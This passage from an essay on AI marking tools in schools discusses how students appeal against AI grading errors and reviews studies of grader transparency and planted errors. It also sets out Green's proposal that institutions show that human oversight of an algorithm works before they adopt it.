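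Students often want more than disclosure. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot of the Colleague AI platform with 21 teachers and more than 600 students in Washington state. Students liked the quick feedback but wanted their teachers to see their work and stay involved. This finding comes largely from teachers' reports, so it may not capture what students would have said in private.

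Information about accuracy can also reassure students without making them better at finding errors. In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 81 programming students details of how an AI grader worked and how accurate it was, and told another 74 only that an AI was grading them. On a scale from −2 to 2, the informed students agreed more strongly that the grader was accurate (0.90 compared with 0.59), but they were no more willing to let it grade a test. They had been told that the grader was occasionally wrong and advised to reword any answer it marked wrong. Rewording might get a student past an error without anyone learning that the grader had made it. The trial did not measure whether students challenged wrong grades.

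Swanson thinks students challenge an AI more readily than a teacher. In his classes, a student will say the AI got something wrong and ask for full credit, but would not tell him directly that he had made the mistake. He has restored points several times, usually because a screenshot cut off part of the work or the writing was too faint for the tool to read. This is one teacher's impression, and he built the tool himself. The effect might weaken if students believed he had checked each mark carefully, because they would then be challenging him.

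Students who don't appeal against a generous mark may not have noticed the error. Li and colleagues deliberately introduced grading errors in an experiment that Orgill and colleagues later summarised. Students were less likely to suspect a mistake when the grader wrongly accepted their answer, and learned less as a result. Wrongly rejected answers harmed only some students' learning, probably that of the less engaged ones.

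A student's confidence probably also affects whether they appeal. Suppose 40 students, half of them confident and half hesitant, receive marks that are too low. If 12 of the confident students and two of the hesitant ones appeal successfully, 26 wrong marks remain, 18 of them belonging to hesitant students. A school can reduce this unfairness by using each successful appeal to look for the same software error in other students' work. If one student shows that the software missed faint handwriting, someone should check the other faint scripts. Swanson and one of his administrators also agreed that a teacher should regrade contested work by hand, which keeps the AI's mark from affecting the new one.

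### Showing that oversight works before relying on it

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that institutions should have to produce this kind of evidence before they adopt a system. He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and found that most research contradicts their central assumption that people can provide that oversight. Such policies can make matters worse by making a faulty system seem safe and shifting the blame to the person supervising it. He also thinks judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own.

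Green proposes a two-stage process called *institutional oversight*. First, the agency explains in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision and shows that people can oversee it. Developers would test the arrangement on laypeople, which is cheap and exposes obvious problems, and then on the professionals who will use it. The agency would also plan how to monitor those professionals after adoption. Second, the public or an elected body reviews the report and can refuse approval. Green models this on a rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. A school district could similarly present a marking tool's catch rate and false override rate to its board at a public meeting.

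The suitable role for software depends on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs. Marking multiple-choice answers needs little discretion, and software does it reliably, so Green's scheme would leave it mostly to the software. Deciding whether a student cheated needs much more discretion, and if the detector is unreliable, people should decide without it. People would keep marking essays themselves unless tests showed that a particular tool improved their marking.

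The test described above would be expensive for a single school to run just to find out whether a tool saves time, though an exam board could easily afford it. Two people each mark 250 scripts, and reviewers then check them. At 12 minutes to mark a script and eight to check one, that takes about 133 hours, or roughly £4,700 at the Eedi trial's hourly rate. If 100 schools shared the cost, each would pay £47, but the result might not apply equally to all of them. AI marks agreed with examiners much more often at some British universities than at others, so each school would still need a small check on its own students' work.

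A strict rule that requires evidence before a tool is used could delay some tools that would help. In the pooled experiments, people generally did better with AI than without it, and nobody requires a tired teacher to prove her accuracy before she marks alone. Green partly meets this objection by limiting his proposal to decisions above some threshold of importance. Comments on a practice essay would probably fall below it, while degree marks and misconduct findings would not. For decisions above the threshold, a district could make suppliers pay for the test as a condition of sale. The district should choose the planted errors itself, because a supplier would be tempted to plant easy ones.
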